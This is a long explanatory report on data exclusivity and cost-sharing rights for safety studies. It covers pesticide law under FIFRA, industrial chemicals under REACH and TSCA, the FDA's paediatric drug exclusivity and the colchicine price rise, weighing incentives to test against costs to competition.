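In November 2025 the EU adopted a law to bring together the chemicals data held by its agencies. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2455 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) requires ECHA to set up a common data platform by 2 January 2029 and add older data by 2036. Authorities will be able to see all the data, including confidential information. The public will see only what is already allowed by the law under which a firm submitted the data.

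Article 20 lets authorities use data on the platform to make and enforce EU law and to check whether a company's submission is complete. They cannot use the data to meet a company's legal obligations for it, unless an existing law already provides for sharing. Without this limit, authorities could use everything on the platform to approve everyone's products, and data submitters would lose much of their right to payment. A company that needs a study from 2021 for its REACH registration will therefore still have to pay for it, even after the study appears on the platform.

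An authority can, however, use one company's study as evidence that a competitor's chemical is dangerous, as EPA can under FIFRA. The preamble to the EU regulation refers to protecting companies' "legitimate expectations" when they generate or submit data. The US Supreme Court used a similar idea in *Monsanto*, but the EU legislature applied it in advance by leaving existing rights in place.

The regulation will also make it harder to hide a study with a bad result. From 2 November 2027, companies and laboratories must notify ECHA of the studies they commission for regulatory purposes, giving the substance, the laboratory and the planned dates. ECHA will keep the notifications confidential until the company submits the related dossier, but authorities will have access from the start. If a company notifies a study and then leaves it out of its dossier, the authorities can ask what happened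 to it.

The notification requirement addresses one problem that payment for data does not solve, but only for tests that a company decides to run. It could even discourage a company from commissioning an optional study, because an unwelcome result would be harder to hide. Enforcement is also fairly limited. Member states must introduce penalties, but the regulation does not make notification a condition of selling the product.

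The EU has also added some public funding. ECHA can now commission its own studies when it can't get the results it needs under existing laws, and can require companies to supply samples for free. It will publish the results on the platform. Companies must still prove that they comply with the law, so these studies supplement their testing.

### Proposed changes to REACH

The Commission has also been working on a revision of REACH itself. H2 Compliance's *EU REACH Revision*, a consultancy's summary from May 2025, describes a draft that was then in circulation. The summary was partly AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for the exact wording. It lists two changes to data sharing:

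- During the twelve years, firms could get access to studies on structurally similar substances, as well as on the substance they want to register.
- After the twelve years, firms registering other substances could use the summaries.

The first would expand the duty to share, because a company can currently refuse to share a study with firms registering a different substance unless one of that substance's registrants has already used it. The second would mostly write ECHA's current practice into the law. During the twelve years, the data submitter can't refuse to share with firms registering the same substance, so H2 Compliance's term "data exclusivity period" is misleading.

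The draft would also make registrations expire after ten years. If Article 25(3) kept its present wording, renewing a registration would probably not restart the twelve years for its studies, because the period runs from when a firm submitted each study's summary.

H2 Compliance expected a formal proposal by the end of 2025. The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (August 2026) reported that no major changes to REACH were expected soon. The draft's changes are not law, and companies still have to share and pay for data under Articles 25 to 27 and the 2016 regulation.

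## Have pesticide and chemical firms tested more because of these rights?

The rights have probably led to a little more testing. Pesticide firms have clearly wanted the extra exclusivity that Congress offered for small crops, and some may have run trials to get it. But FIFRA and REACH require most of the tests anyway, and none of the figures from EPA or ECHA isolates the effect of the rights.

A firm must give EPA a full set of toxicity studies before selling a new weedkiller. It would have to do so even without exclusivity, so a full file at EPA isn't evidence that exclusivity led to more testing. The best comparison would be between firms with the same duty to test, some with rights in the results and some without, but no such comparison is available. Congress raised the data requirements for pesticides and created the first data rights in the same 1972 Act, the courts then changed what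 those rights meant, and Congress rewrote them in 1978. In the EU, REACH introduced its registration duty and twelve-year rule together.

Data rights might increase testing by bringing more products to registration, each with the standard tests, or by leading firms to run more or better tests on each product. In the weedkiller example at the start, exclusivity only brought in another product. More products bring more data, but also more chemicals to worry about. With an extra study of a chemical already in use, people learn more about something they are already exposed to.

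### More products

Exclusivity should matter most for products that cost a lot to develop and little to copy. *Compensating Manufacturers Submitting Health and Safety Data to Support Product Registrations* cites a 1977 Senate report that put the average cost of a pesticide's health and safety data at $5m to $7m. By the trial court's figures in Monsanto's case, that was roughly the cost of one year of development, and development took several years.

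That makes the data a fairly small part of the investment, but exclusivity also delays the rival's product, which helps the first firm recover the cost of its laboratory work and failures as well as its data. Exclusivity could plausibly have changed some decisions about which pesticides to develop.

These cost figures are more than forty years old and came from disputes over who should pay. Congress was debating data compensation when the Senate report appeared, and Monsanto had a strong incentive to emphasize its costs in court. Development costs also don't show how many pesticides firms would have abandoned without exclusivity.

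Patents make the effect of exclusivity harder to measure, because a count of new pesticides would mix products that are patented with products that aren't. A patent normally lasts twenty years from filing. If a firm files ten years before EPA registers its product, the patent and the ten years of exclusivity end together, and exclusivity adds little unless the patent is weak. If the firm has no patent, exclusivity may be all that keeps a copy off the market.

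Data rules may also matter less to small firms than other obstacles do. The same *Indiana Law Journal* note quotes a 1983 article by Davies, who listed the cost of factories, the cash needed to license patents or screen chemicals, and the need for a sales network. Davies thought a small firm couldn't get into pesticide manufacturing even if every regulatory requirement disappeared. This argument is more convincing for a firm inventing a pesticide than for one copying an old product, because the copier doesn't need to screen chemicals.

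### More uses on small crops

The 1996 minor-use extension is the closest thing in pesticide law to a pure incentive, because a firm can sell a weedkiller for maize without submitting data to support its use on papaya.

EPA's *Petitions Requesting to Extend the Exclusive Use Period for an Active Ingredient* listed firms' petitions for 56 active ingredients as of September 2026. EPA had granted extensions for 49 of them, at least in part, and denied four. One petition had been withdrawn and two were pending. For two ingredients, carfentrazone-ethyl and cyflumetofen, the firm filed a second petition and received another year.

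Each extra year requires three qualifying uses, so the 49 ingredients must have had at least 147 between them. Nine uses earn the maximum, so at most 441 can have counted. EPA registered 901 minor uses in fiscal year 2000 alone, according to its *Report on Minor Uses of Pesticides* (about 2001). EPA may count uses differently in the two cases, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that firms and growers' programmes add most minor uses for other reasons.

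A granted extension does not prove that the firm added the uses to get it. EPA accepts a petition only after it has registered the uses. A firm that added nine uses because growers wanted the product has as good a claim as one that added them only for the extension, and both have good reason to petition.

EPA registered over 750 minor uses in fiscal year 1998, 814 in 1999 and 901 in 2000, but these rights may not explain all of the increase. The 1996 Act also tightened the safety standard for residues in food, and EPA's decisions on residues slowed for a year while it worked out new methods, so some of the later increase may just be EPA catching up. EPA was also giving minor uses priority in its reviews, especially when they involved lower-risk pesticides.

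Congress wanted to know whether the extension worked, so the 1996 Act, as reproduced in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021), required EPA to report within three years on "exclusive use as an incentive for registering new minor uses". EPA answered briefly that there had been only "several specific requests" to use "this incentive", without making clear whether it meant the extension or priority review. The manufacturers' trade association had told EPA that priority for applications combining major and minor uses would be an even greater incentive.

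The low number of early requests doesn't show that extensions failed as an incentive, because firms could add the uses first and petition years later. EPA granted its first extension in 2004. The trade association's comment is more informative, because a faster review lets a firm start selling sooner, while an extension helps only at the end of the exclusive period, and only if a competitor is waiting to enter the market.

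Public money is another explanation for the growth in minor uses. EUMUDA's *Key Actors and Partners in Minor Uses of Plant Production Products* reports a budget of over $37m for the IR-4 programme and credits it with more than 26,000 registrations since 1963. Uses supported by IR-4 can also count towards an extension, and its data on one crop can support registrations for others in the same crop group. In one EPA example, residue data on papaya could support registrations for mango and four other tropical fruits.

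The 1996 Act's smaller right rewards testing more directly, because it covers only new data for a minor use. EPA's *Petitions Filed to Establish New Exclusive Use Periods for a Specific Commodity* listed only nine active ingredients in January 2025. EPA had granted at least part of what firms requested for four of them, denied the requests for another four and not yet decided on one. EPA took almost seven years to grant a 2006 request for the fungicide difenoconazole, and by then only three years of the ten-year period remained.

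The difference between nine ingredients and 56 suggests that firms care mainly about protecting the whole product. The comparison is imperfect because different products qualify for each right, and EPA's delays probably affected the counts too. But it fits the earlier calculation, in which an extension was valuable because it kept competitors away from the whole product.

A better test would look at the timing and number of uses that firms register. If the extension changes what firms do, registrations should bunch just before its seven-year deadline, and more products should end up with exactly three, six or nine uses, where the reward rises, than with four or seven. EPA's list doesn't include the number of uses or their dates, but its registration records might.

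Compensation alone may not be enough to get firms to test pesticides for small crops. In 1988 Congress required firms to update the data on their older pesticides. During the reviews that followed, and before the 1996 Act, firms voluntarily cancelled about 1,000 minor uses. They could claim compensation from anyone who later cited the new studies, but for a crop with few sales there might never be a second seller to pay. Some of the cancellations had other causes, because firms also gave up minor uses first when EPA wanted them to reduce a product's risks. Still, a duty to test can make a firm choose between testing and dropping a use, and firms dropped many uses on small crops.

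### Industrial chemicals in the US

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals, does not generally require companies to test chemicals before selling them, and it gives test results little protection. Lynn Bergeson, a lawyer whose firm handles data-compensation disputes, wrote in PCB007 Magazine that companies cannot claim TSCA health and safety data as confidential. Companies long made such claims anyway, and they can still protect formulas and manufacturing processes.

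TSCA's compensation rule lets a company that runs EPA-ordered tests on a chemical recover part of the cost from the other companies that make it. The rule dates from 1976, two years before FIFRA's present system, but Bergeson says regulators have "largely ignored" it.

In the survey that Wagner used, industrial chemicals were about twice as likely as pesticide ingredients to have no toxicity information. The difference may reflect testing requirements rather than exclusivity, because pesticide makers had to test and chemical makers mostly didn't. The survey also dates from the early 1980s, so much of its pesticide data must predate the 1978 exclusivity rules.

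The lack of a testing requirement explains the missing data on industrial chemicals better than the lack of exclusivity does. Under TSCA, a company that starts making an existing industrial chemical generally doesn't need toxicity data, so it has no reason to pay for it. Giving the first company to test a longer period of exclusivity wouldn't change that. Cost-sharing rights also have little effect if EPA seldom orders tests, because companies then have few costs to share.

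The lack of protection may still discourage companies from testing voluntarily. A company that chooses to investigate an old solvent pays the full cost and can't keep the results secret. But secrecy wouldn't recover the cost either, unless the results helped the company make a better product. The risk of finding a hazard is probably still the stronger deterrent.

In 2016, Congress amended TSCA to give EPA more power to require tests. If EPA uses that power often, the reimbursement rule will matter more, because it will help companies share the cost of tests that EPA has already ordered.

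### Better tests

REACH requires companies to supply data and gives them a right to share the cost, yet many of their dossiers are incomplete. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026), a consultancy's summary of ECHA's latest review, reports "substantial non-compliance in many dossiers". From 2021 to 2025, ECHA evaluated more than 10,000 dossiers and issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 further pieces of information. Most companies registering nanoforms (versions of a substance made of extremely small particles) had not supplied the required toxicity data. ECHA's own statement on the review, reproduced by Certifico (2026), lists data availability and quality among the main problems, along with companies' failure to update their registrations on time.

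Companies that make the same substance register jointly, so one check usually covers several dossiers. The share of deficient dossiers therefore can't be calculated by dividing 1,198 by 10,000, which would give 12 percent. In 2025, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026), ECHA's 214 checks covered nearly 1,200 dossiers. These included 13 from companies that had left a joint submission, and almost all of those 13 were non-compliant.

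Comparing decisions with checks gives a rougher but more useful picture:

| Year | Checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 313 | 208 decisions |
| 2023 | 301 | 251 decisions requesting data |
| 2018 | 286 | More information requested in 211 cases |

The 2024 figures come from Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025), the 2023 figures from JD Supra (2024), and the 2018 figures from Food Packaging Forum (2019). Only the 2018 row gives a true failure rate (74 percent), because the decisions counted in the other rows may follow checks begun in earlier years.

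None of these figures is a rate for REACH as a whole, because ECHA looks for dossiers with problems, and in 2023 it deliberately chose ones that might have gaps. Britain, which has run its own version of REACH since leaving the EU, had a somewhat better result in a very small sample. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* reports that the British regulator checked 13 dossiers on new substances and issued draft decisions on six.

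A gap can also have causes other than a company skipping a test to save money. REACH discourages new animal tests, so companies may argue that results from a similar chemical are good enough, and ECHA may disagree. But the gaps are too common for cost sharing to have solved the problem. REACH already requires companies that need the same study to share its cost, so free riding can't be the main reason such studies are missing.

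Weak checking is a more likely reason. A company can usually start selling three weeks after it files, and by the end of 2025 ECHA had checked only about a third of the dossiers for substances above 100 tonnes a year. If two companies split a required €300,000 study, each pays €150,000. If they leave it out, and there is a one-in-three chance that ECHA will notice and make them do it, each expects to pay €50,000. The real odds of getting caught are higher because ECHA picks suspicious dossiers, and national authorities can also impose penalties. With ten companies, each would pay €30,000 for the study or expect to pay €10,000 if they left it out, so leaving it out is still cheaper.

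REACH doesn't offer exclusivity, so it provides no evidence on whether exclusivity would produce better studies. But exclusivity would have the same weakness if a company could earn it with an incomplete file. Under FIFRA, EPA generally reviews the required studies on a new active ingredient before the product goes on sale, so a company that leaves one out risks delaying its own launch. The company therefore has a reason to complete the file even if no competitor ever pays to use it.

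## What happened when drug makers were offered exclusivity for extra trials?

Drug makers ran hundreds of trials in children, of a kind they had rarely run without a reward. Since 1997, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to offer a firm six more months without generic competition if it completes the paediatric studies the agency requests. The results are better evidence on incentives than anything in pesticide or chemicals law, because the drugs were already on sale and the firms could decline. But the reward depends on a drug's total sales, which are mostly to adults, and has often been worth many times the cost of the trials.

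### The periods on offer

Most drug exclusivity rewards trials that a firm has to run anyway. In the US, a drug with a new active substance gets five years from approval before a rival can apply to sell a copy by relying on the original trials. Biological medicines get twelve years. According to Lietzan, the original file may cost more than $1bn to produce, and the file for a copy only a few million. Since 2012, certain drugs for infections have had five years on top of the usual five. Zhao uses this extension to study antibiotic development.

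Firms can earn two shorter periods of exclusivity for trials on drugs that may already be on the market. A firm gets three years for new clinical studies that the FDA needs to approve a product or a change to one, such as a new use. When the studies support a change, rivals can still copy the older version. A firm gets six months for studies in children, and these delay copies of all versions of the drug, for every use.

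Generic makers don't need to cite the trials in children, so a right over those trials alone would be worth nothing. Congress therefore rewarded firms for running them by delaying competition for the whole product, as it had done a year earlier with the minor-use extension for pesticides. The six-month delay extends whatever patents or exclusivity the drug still has, so it isn't strictly a right in the data.

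In the EU, a generic maker can't rely on the original firm's data for eight years after the original drug is approved. For the next two years, it can apply for approval but can't sell its version. The original firm can get one further year of protection for a significant new use. A reform that will change these rules enters into force on 23 December 2026 (RAPS, *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month*, 2026), and the new rules take effect 24 months later (HSF Kramer, *Overview and Legislative Timeline*, 2026).

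New drugs will then get eight years of data protection and only one year of market protection. According to the Council of the EU's *The pharma package*, a firm can earn another year in several ways, including by running comparative trials, and one more year for an additional use. The maximum is still eleven years, but firms will have to earn a year that every new drug used to get automatically. Whether they run more comparative trials as a result won't be known for a long time.

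### What the FDA asks for

Doctors have long given children drugs that firms had tested only in adults. Historically, only about a quarter of drugs approved in the US had enough pediatric data to support instructions for treating children (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program*, 2007). In 1994 the FDA encouraged firms to collect more data, but it neither required this nor offered anything in return, and firms ran very few new studies. In 1997 Congress added the six months of extra exclusivity.

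The FDA issues a "written request" that specifies the disease, the number of studies, how many children to enrol and the design of the trials. Companies often start the process. Of the 394 requests the FDA had issued by August 2010, 320 followed a company's proposal, according to *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations*. If a company declines, the FDA can ask for the research to go ahead under a grant from the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health. The company then gets no reward, according to PharmExec's *Kid Tested, Government Approved*.

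By early 2007 the programme had produced more than 300 studies and changes to the labels of more than 115 products. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* (Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues, 2024) counted 254 drugs that had earned the extension by the end of 2023.

The contrast between 1994 and the years after 1997 is the strongest evidence that the incentive worked, since the FDA wanted much the same thing both times. Later totals are harder to interpret because a second law, the Pediatric Research Equity Act, requires some paediatric studies. Between September 2007 and June 2010, firms completed more studies under the requirement alone (151) than under the incentive alone (51), and another 71 under both. But the Institute of Medicine explains that the requirement applies only in specific situations, so the incentive can still produce studies that the FDA can't order.

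### Trials that found bad news

A firm earns the six months of exclusivity by doing the studies, whatever they find. KEI (2023), a group that campaigns on access to medicines, calls this unusual for a drug incentive. This matters because the risk of a bad result is one of the main reasons firms avoid optional tests.

The trials produced many unfavorable results. Li and colleagues looked at the 59 drugs for which firms submitted studies between 2002 and 2004, covering 137 trials and almost 23,000 children. The results led to important label changes for 20 of the drugs. Twelve did not work in children, nine got new safety information and five got new doses, with some overlap. In a 2018 study reported by RAPS, Sinha and colleagues examined 54 drugs that earned exclusivity between 2007 and 2012. For 31 of them, at least one study showed that the drug was safe and effective in children. For the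 other 23, no study did.

Studies of antidepressants done for paediatric exclusivity supplied most of the data behind the FDA advisers' vote for a warning that some of these drugs increase suicidal thinking and behaviour in young patients. One antidepressant in Li and colleagues' sample showed no benefit in children and received the warning. Its maker had run eight trials and still made an estimated net gain of $242m.

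Unlike a refund of testing costs, a reward of this size can make up for the risk of finding a hazard. However, Li and colleagues did not estimate what a bad result might cost a firm in lost sales or lawsuits. Firms that already suspected a problem may also have turned the FDA down. By August 2010, the FDA had made 394 requests, but only 173 drugs had earned exclusivity, though some of the studies were presumably still under way.

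### What firms earned

Li and colleagues chose nine of the 59 drugs, one from each therapeutic area. They estimated the cost of the trials from databases of past contracts, and estimated the income from six more months of sales after subtracting discounts, production and marketing costs, and tax. The table shows six of the nine drugs, with amounts in 2005 dollars.

| Condition | Cost of trials, after tax | Income from six months, after tax | What changed on the label |
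|---|---|---|---|
| Gastric reflux | $6.9m | $514.8m | Approved for ages 1 to 17 |
| Depression and anxiety | $34.7m | $277.2m | No benefit shown; suicide warning |
| Brittle bone disease | $7.7m | $215.5m | Not recommended; no change in pain or fractures |
| Attention deficit disorder | $30.1m | $99.7m | Higher doses brought no extra benefit |
| High blood pressure | $10.4m | $51.3m | New doses for children |
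| Bacterial infection | $13.2m | $4.3m | Approved for infants, but not for meningitis |

Across the nine drugs, the median firm gained $134m after paying for its trials. The maker of the reflux drug earned about $74 in profit for every dollar it spent, while the maker of the antibiotic lost $8.9m. There was almost no correlation between the cost of the trials and the income from exclusivity.

These figures are probably too high for a typical drug. Five of the nine sold more than $1bn a year, compared with 13 of the full 59. The costs also leave out animal studies and new formulations for children, such as liquids. And Li and colleagues treated all sales in the six months as a gain, although a brand keeps some customers after generics arrive. Sarpatwari and colleagues assumed instead that generics would take 55 percent of the market in that time. If I apply that figure to the nine drugs, all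 but the antibiotic still make money.

On Li and colleagues' assumptions, a firm keeps about 16 cents for each dollar of a drug's annual sales. At the median trial cost of $10.4m, it would break even at sales of roughly $66m a year, or $120m if generics would have taken only 55 percent of the market. Many drugs sell less than that, but the study's figures for how many are inconsistent. Median sales for the 59 drugs are $181m in the text, yet a table shows only 18 of them below $200m.

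More recent figures for cancer drugs show a similar spread. For the four drugs with estimates of both costs and revenue, Sarpatwari and colleagues found that the trials cost manufacturers an average of $39m per drug and brought in $309m of extra revenue. That revenue ranged from $42m for eribulin, which may barely have covered its costs, to $741m for ruxolitinib. Some of the revenue is projected, because generics of those two drugs had not yet arrived. The revenue figures also overstate profits.

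The Children's Oncology Group, a nonprofit network supported by the National Cancer Institute, ran nine of the twelve trials. The manufacturers paid the group, but they also relied on a network that public money had helped to build. The manufacturers received all of the exclusivity, as pesticide companies do when government-funded crop studies count towards their extensions.

### Did firms test the drugs that children needed?

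The extension is worth most for a drug that sells well to adults, whether or not many children take it. Olson and Yin (2018), in *Examining Firm Responses to R&D Policy*, tested whether this affected which drugs firms studied. They used sales to measure the reward's value and the number of children with the relevant disease to measure medical importance. The two measures are largely unrelated, so their effects can be estimated separately.

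Firms were more likely to study drugs with larger sales, but Olson and Yin found little evidence that a drug's importance to children made any difference. An earlier conference version, *Examining Firm Responses to Innovation Policy*, covered drugs approved between 1990 and 2007 and reported that a 10 percent increase in sales raised the probability of earning exclusivity by 76 percent. The direction of that effect is more believable than its size, which looks too large to be right because two such increases would triple the probability.

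The FDA didn't correct the bias. According to the conference version, the agency was also more likely to send written requests for drugs with high revenue, including revenue from adults. This is less surprising given that four in five requests followed a company's proposal. Companies therefore had a lot of influence over which drugs the requests covered, even though the FDA wrote the specifications.

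Li and colleagues found that firms also studied drugs with smaller sales, and they cite government figures showing that most participating products sold less than $200m a year. This is consistent with Olson and Yin. Most drugs are not big sellers, so smaller ones can make up much of the total even if each is less likely to be studied than a blockbuster.

Olson and Yin's measure of need is the weaker part of their argument. It counts sick children, so it gives a lot of weight to common illnesses and very little to rare, deadly ones. Cancer is rare in children, yet 42 of the 254 drugs that have earned the extension treat it. A measure that also included the severity of a disease and whether other treatments exist might show a closer connection between need and which drugs firms tested. So I'm fairly confident that sales drove firms' choices, but less confident that children's needs played no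 part.

Firms also tended to wait. Olson and Yin found that firms favoured older drugs with less patent life left, and the conference version of their paper says they gave priority to drugs whose patents had less than five years to run. The four cancer drugs earned their extensions between 11 and 13 years after approval. Waiting makes sense for a firm because the extra six months come at the end of the drug's protection however early it does the trials, and waiting lets it see how well the drug sells first. Meanwhile, doctors have to treat children without the data.

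The incentive doesn't apply to drugs with no protection left to extend. Public money has to pay for studies of those drugs, and GAO's *Pediatric Drug Research* lists National Institutes of Health spending on trials of off-patent drugs.

### Colchicine

Colchicine is a very old treatment for gout. Several US companies sold it cheaply for decades, although the FDA had never approved it. In the 2000s the FDA began pushing makers of unapproved drugs to apply for approval, and in 2009 it approved Colcrys, URL Pharma's brand of colchicine. The company's evidence included a one-week trial in 185 patients, according to RheumNow's *Colchicine Approval Took a Huge Toll on CMS* (2020). In return, the FDA gave URL Pharma three years of exclusivity for treating acute gout.

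URL Pharma then sued the other manufacturers, and the FDA ordered the unapproved versions off the market. The price rose more than fiftyfold, from $0.09 to $4.85 a pill, according to a 2010 *New England Journal of Medicine* article by Kesselheim and Solomon, quoted in MedRants' *How the government bent the cost curve in the wrong direction*. The increase was smaller but still very large for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, which went from paying $0.24 to $4.20 a pill after accounting for rebates and inflation.

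UCLA Health's *A sharp increase in the price of the gout drug colchicine* reports that the price of a prescription rose from $11.25 in 2009 to $190.49 in 2011. Use of the drug fell by 17 percent over those two years and by 27 percent over the following decade, and patients' gout was less well controlled.

The trial compared different doses, which was useful for a drug that nobody had tested to modern standards. But it is hard to argue that this information was worth a price of nearly $5 a pill, and Harvard Medical School describes a later study that found the approval was not worth it for patients.

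Exclusivity was only one cause of the price increase. It normally keeps a high price high for longer by delaying new competitors. Here the FDA also removed competitors that were already selling the drug, which made a cheap drug expensive. Patents kept the price up after the three years of exclusivity ended. Healio's *Colchicine prices remain high despite introduction of generics* (2020) quotes a researcher who pointed out that Colcrys had patents until 2029 on a drug that was centuries old.

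Under both the paediatric programme and three-year exclusivity, the reward did not depend on what the trial cost or how much anyone learned from it. The FDA decides how many paediatric studies it wants and how large they should be, but a company that wants three years of exclusivity has a reason to run the smallest trial that will win approval.

### Does longer exclusivity produce more drugs?

Rewards for extra trials are a small part of drug exclusivity. Its main purpose is to make developing a new drug worthwhile, including the trials that approval requires. It is hard to measure whether exclusivity does this, because most new drugs in a country get the same period of protection and also have patents.

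In *Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs*, Gaessler and Wagner (2019) avoided this problem by studying 920 drug candidates whose developers faced a challenge to a European patent before the drug was approved or abandoned. (This Wagner is the economist Stefan Wagner, not the legal scholar quoted earlier.) If the European Patent Office revoked the patent, data exclusivity became the drug's main protection, and the firm could expect fewer years without competition.

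A simple comparison could be misleading, because firms probably defend patents harder when a drug looks promising. Gaessler and Wagner therefore used a nearly random difference in who hears the challenge to a patent. The examiner who granted the patent sometimes sits on the panel, depending largely on which colleagues are free. Panels that included that examiner were about five percentage points less likely to revoke the patent.

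Gaessler and Wagner estimated in 2019 that losing a year of expected exclusivity lowered a project's chance of approval by 3.5 percentage points, from an average of 30.5 percent. The reduction was 4.6 points for early-stage projects, which still had most of their spending ahead, and there was no clear effect for later ones. Large firms, which had other projects to turn to, reacted more than small ones. In a later summary, Gaessler and Wagner put the relative reduction at about 16 percent, compared with the 11 percent implied by their 2019 figures.

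This is good evidence that firms respond to the length of their protection, but only indirect evidence about data exclusivity, because the differences in protection came from patents. Gaessler and Wagner note that patents usually outlast data exclusivity in Europe, so an extra year of data exclusivity would change nothing for most drugs. It would matter for drugs with weak patents or very long trials. The study also covers only projects that firms had already started, so it can't show how many others they chose not to start.

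Gupta (2023), in *One product, many patents*, found that firms with several patents on one drug delayed generics substantially, but that the longer monopolies led to minimal increases in new drug development. This may be compatible with Gaessler and Wagner's finding. The firms they studied learned, while they could still abandon a project, that they would have less protection. A firm that extends its monopoly on an existing drug gets more money for work it has already done. Paediatric exclusivity also comes late in a drug's life, but a firm has to run another trial to get it.

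### How large does the reward have to be?

Congress has considered cutting the six months to three. By Li and colleagues' figures, eight of the nine drugs would still have made money, with a median gain of $64m. Assuming generics would otherwise have taken only 55 percent of the market, the number falls to seven. A shorter period would save buyers a lot on the best-selling drugs, but Li and colleagues warned that firms might stop testing drugs with small sales, such as treatments for infections and high blood pressure. Any fixed period long enough to reward testing those drugs is far too generous for the best-selling ones.

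The EU's reform tries to limit the problem for antibiotics. A firm that develops a new antibiotic may receive a voucher for an extra year of market protection, which it can use on any of its drugs or sell to another company. But no company can use a voucher on a product with sales of more than €490m a year in the previous four years (Council of the EU, 2025). This roughly limits how much a voucher can cost health systems, but it doesn't tie the reward to the cost of research.

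If the government had instead paid companies directly for the trials of the four cancer drugs, at twice what the trials cost, it would have spent about $78m per drug. That is a quarter of the extra revenue the companies got from exclusivity. Direct payment would require a budget and a way to check what the trials really cost. Exclusivity requires neither, which is probably much of its appeal to legislators.

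The paediatric programme shows that firms will run tests they could have refused, including tests that may reveal a hazard, when a regulator specifies the work and rewards them generously whatever the result. It is much weaker evidence for letting firms choose their own tests, or for a reward that only refunds their costs. The value of the reward also depended on the product having large sales and a competitor whose entry the regulator could delay.

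## What do these rights cost in competition, repeated tests and secrecy?

In return for the paediatric drug trials, patients and insurers waited another six months for cheaper copies. Exclusivity over pesticide data has a similar effect, as farmers may have only one seller until a rival can rely on the studies or repeat them. Repeating the studies wastes money and animals. Secrecy is a separate problem, but the law can avoid much of it by stopping rivals from using a firm's study to register their own products. The firm then loses less by letting them read it.

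### Higher prices and fewer sellers

In the weedkiller example, a sole seller earned $50m before test costs, while two sellers earned $30m between them. The table adds the farmers' gain, which is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. It is based on the assumption that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and it excludes any harm the weedkiller does.

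| Outcome | Buyers' gain | Firms' gain after test costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No product | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Exclusivity, one seller | $25m | $30m | $55m |
| Compensation, two sellers | $67m | $10m | $77m |
| Two sellers, each running the tests | $67m | −$10m | $57m |

A second seller cuts the mark-up over production costs by nearly two-thirds, and farmers buy about 63 percent more. Farmers gain $42m and the firms lose $20m. The $22m difference comes from sales to farmers who would have paid more than the weedkiller cost to make but less than a sole seller charged.

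Exclusivity is worth $55m when compared with having no product, as its defenders compare it, but critics compare it with compensation and see a loss of $22m. With these numbers, exclusivity is better if there is more than about a 28 percent chance that firms wouldn't develop the product if they could expect only compensation. Exclusivity is hardest to defend for a product already on sale, as colchicine was, because buyers would have had it anyway.

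Regulators can't observe that chance, and firms have an interest in exaggerating it. In 1980 the law professors Thomas McGarity and Sidney Shapiro examined a related claim, that firms needed to keep their safety data secret to make innovation profitable. The Cato Institute's *Trade Secrets and Disclosure*, a summary from that year, reports that they found industry had not proved this. Patents and imperfect competition already gave firms considerable protection, and McGarity and Shapiro wanted manufacturers to have to show that they needed more.

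Monsanto told the Supreme Court that if Congress repealed FIFRA, "research and testing at Monsanto would necessarily proceed". The government quoted this in the Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Appellant* (1984) and replied that competitors would then be free to copy Monsanto's unpatented pesticides without any data. On this view, FIFRA's exclusivity and compensation rights give a firm more protection from competition than it would have without the Act. The government also described the rules for food additives, which included no such rights. Only the first maker of an additive needed approval, its safety data were open to the public, and competitors could sell copies without applying.

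The government's comparison is incomplete, because without FIFRA Monsanto wouldn't have had to pay for the required tests either. But Monsanto's statement also weakens the claim that firms test only because they have rights in the results, though Monsanto was trying to win a case and its statement doesn't show how much testing would have continued.

### Repeated tests

A rival that doesn't want to wait for exclusivity to end can run the tests again. In the table, repeating them costs $20m, but the total is still slightly higher than with one seller because lower prices more than make up for the waste. Sharing the original studies would bring the same competition for $20m less.

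Longer exclusivity makes repeating the tests more attractive to rivals. Suppose a rival would earn $4m a year from the product and could repeat the tests in three years for $20m. If exclusivity lasts seven years, repeating the tests lets it enter four years early and earn an extra $16m, which is less than the tests cost, so it waits. If exclusivity lasts ten years, it can enter seven years early and earn an extra $28m, so it repeats the tests. The first firm then has the market to itself for three years instead of seven. This example ignores interest and any compensation the rival would owe after waiting. EPA's view that few firms would repeat a full set of tests suggests that doing so is rarely profitable for a whole product, but repeating a single study might be.

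Repeating animal studies also raises ethical concerns, which is why REACH bans repeat tests on vertebrates and requires firms to share their data. McGarity and Shapiro had the same concern about human trials, and listed less repetition as a benefit of publishing data. But publication alone doesn't prevent repetition, because a rival that can read a study but isn't allowed to rely on it still has to run its own.

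Secrecy can also lead to unnecessary tests. *Secrecy and Access in an Innovation Intensive Economy* (Lyndon, 2007) mentions a lawsuit over an EPA programme in which companies volunteered to collect or produce missing data on high-volume chemicals. The parties disputed whether the programme encouraged new animal studies when EPA could have made companies disclose results they already had.

Repeating a study can be useful because a second laboratory may catch the first one's mistakes. But data rights are a poor way to get this benefit, because a rival repeats the studies it needs for registration, whether or not anyone doubts the originals. Letting outside scientists examine the original study is usually a cheaper check.

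### Raising a rival's costs

Compensation can also keep competitors out. Suppose an established pesticide maker fills a gap in EPA's data with a $2m study. Later applicants can no longer cite the gap as a reason for not having the data, so a small rival would have to pay $1m under an equal split. If the rival expected to earn only $800,000 before that payment, it would stay out. If its entry would have reduced the established firm's profit by $3m, the study was a good investment regardless of its results.

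The study may still be useful, and a firm's motive doesn't make the results less reliable. But firms may choose expensive studies that meet a requirement and add little, because they can pass part of the bill to their competitors. FIFRA's selective method and REACH's rule that firms pay only for data they need both reduce this risk, since a rival can refuse to pay for studies it doesn't require. Neither helps much when a required study cost too much. Arbitrators could disallow excessive costs, but FIFRA doesn't require them to do so.

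A data submitter can also hold up competitors through delay, such as the four months available under REACH. This harm is plausible, but its size is unknown because nobody seems to have measured how often firms use data rights mainly to obstruct competitors.

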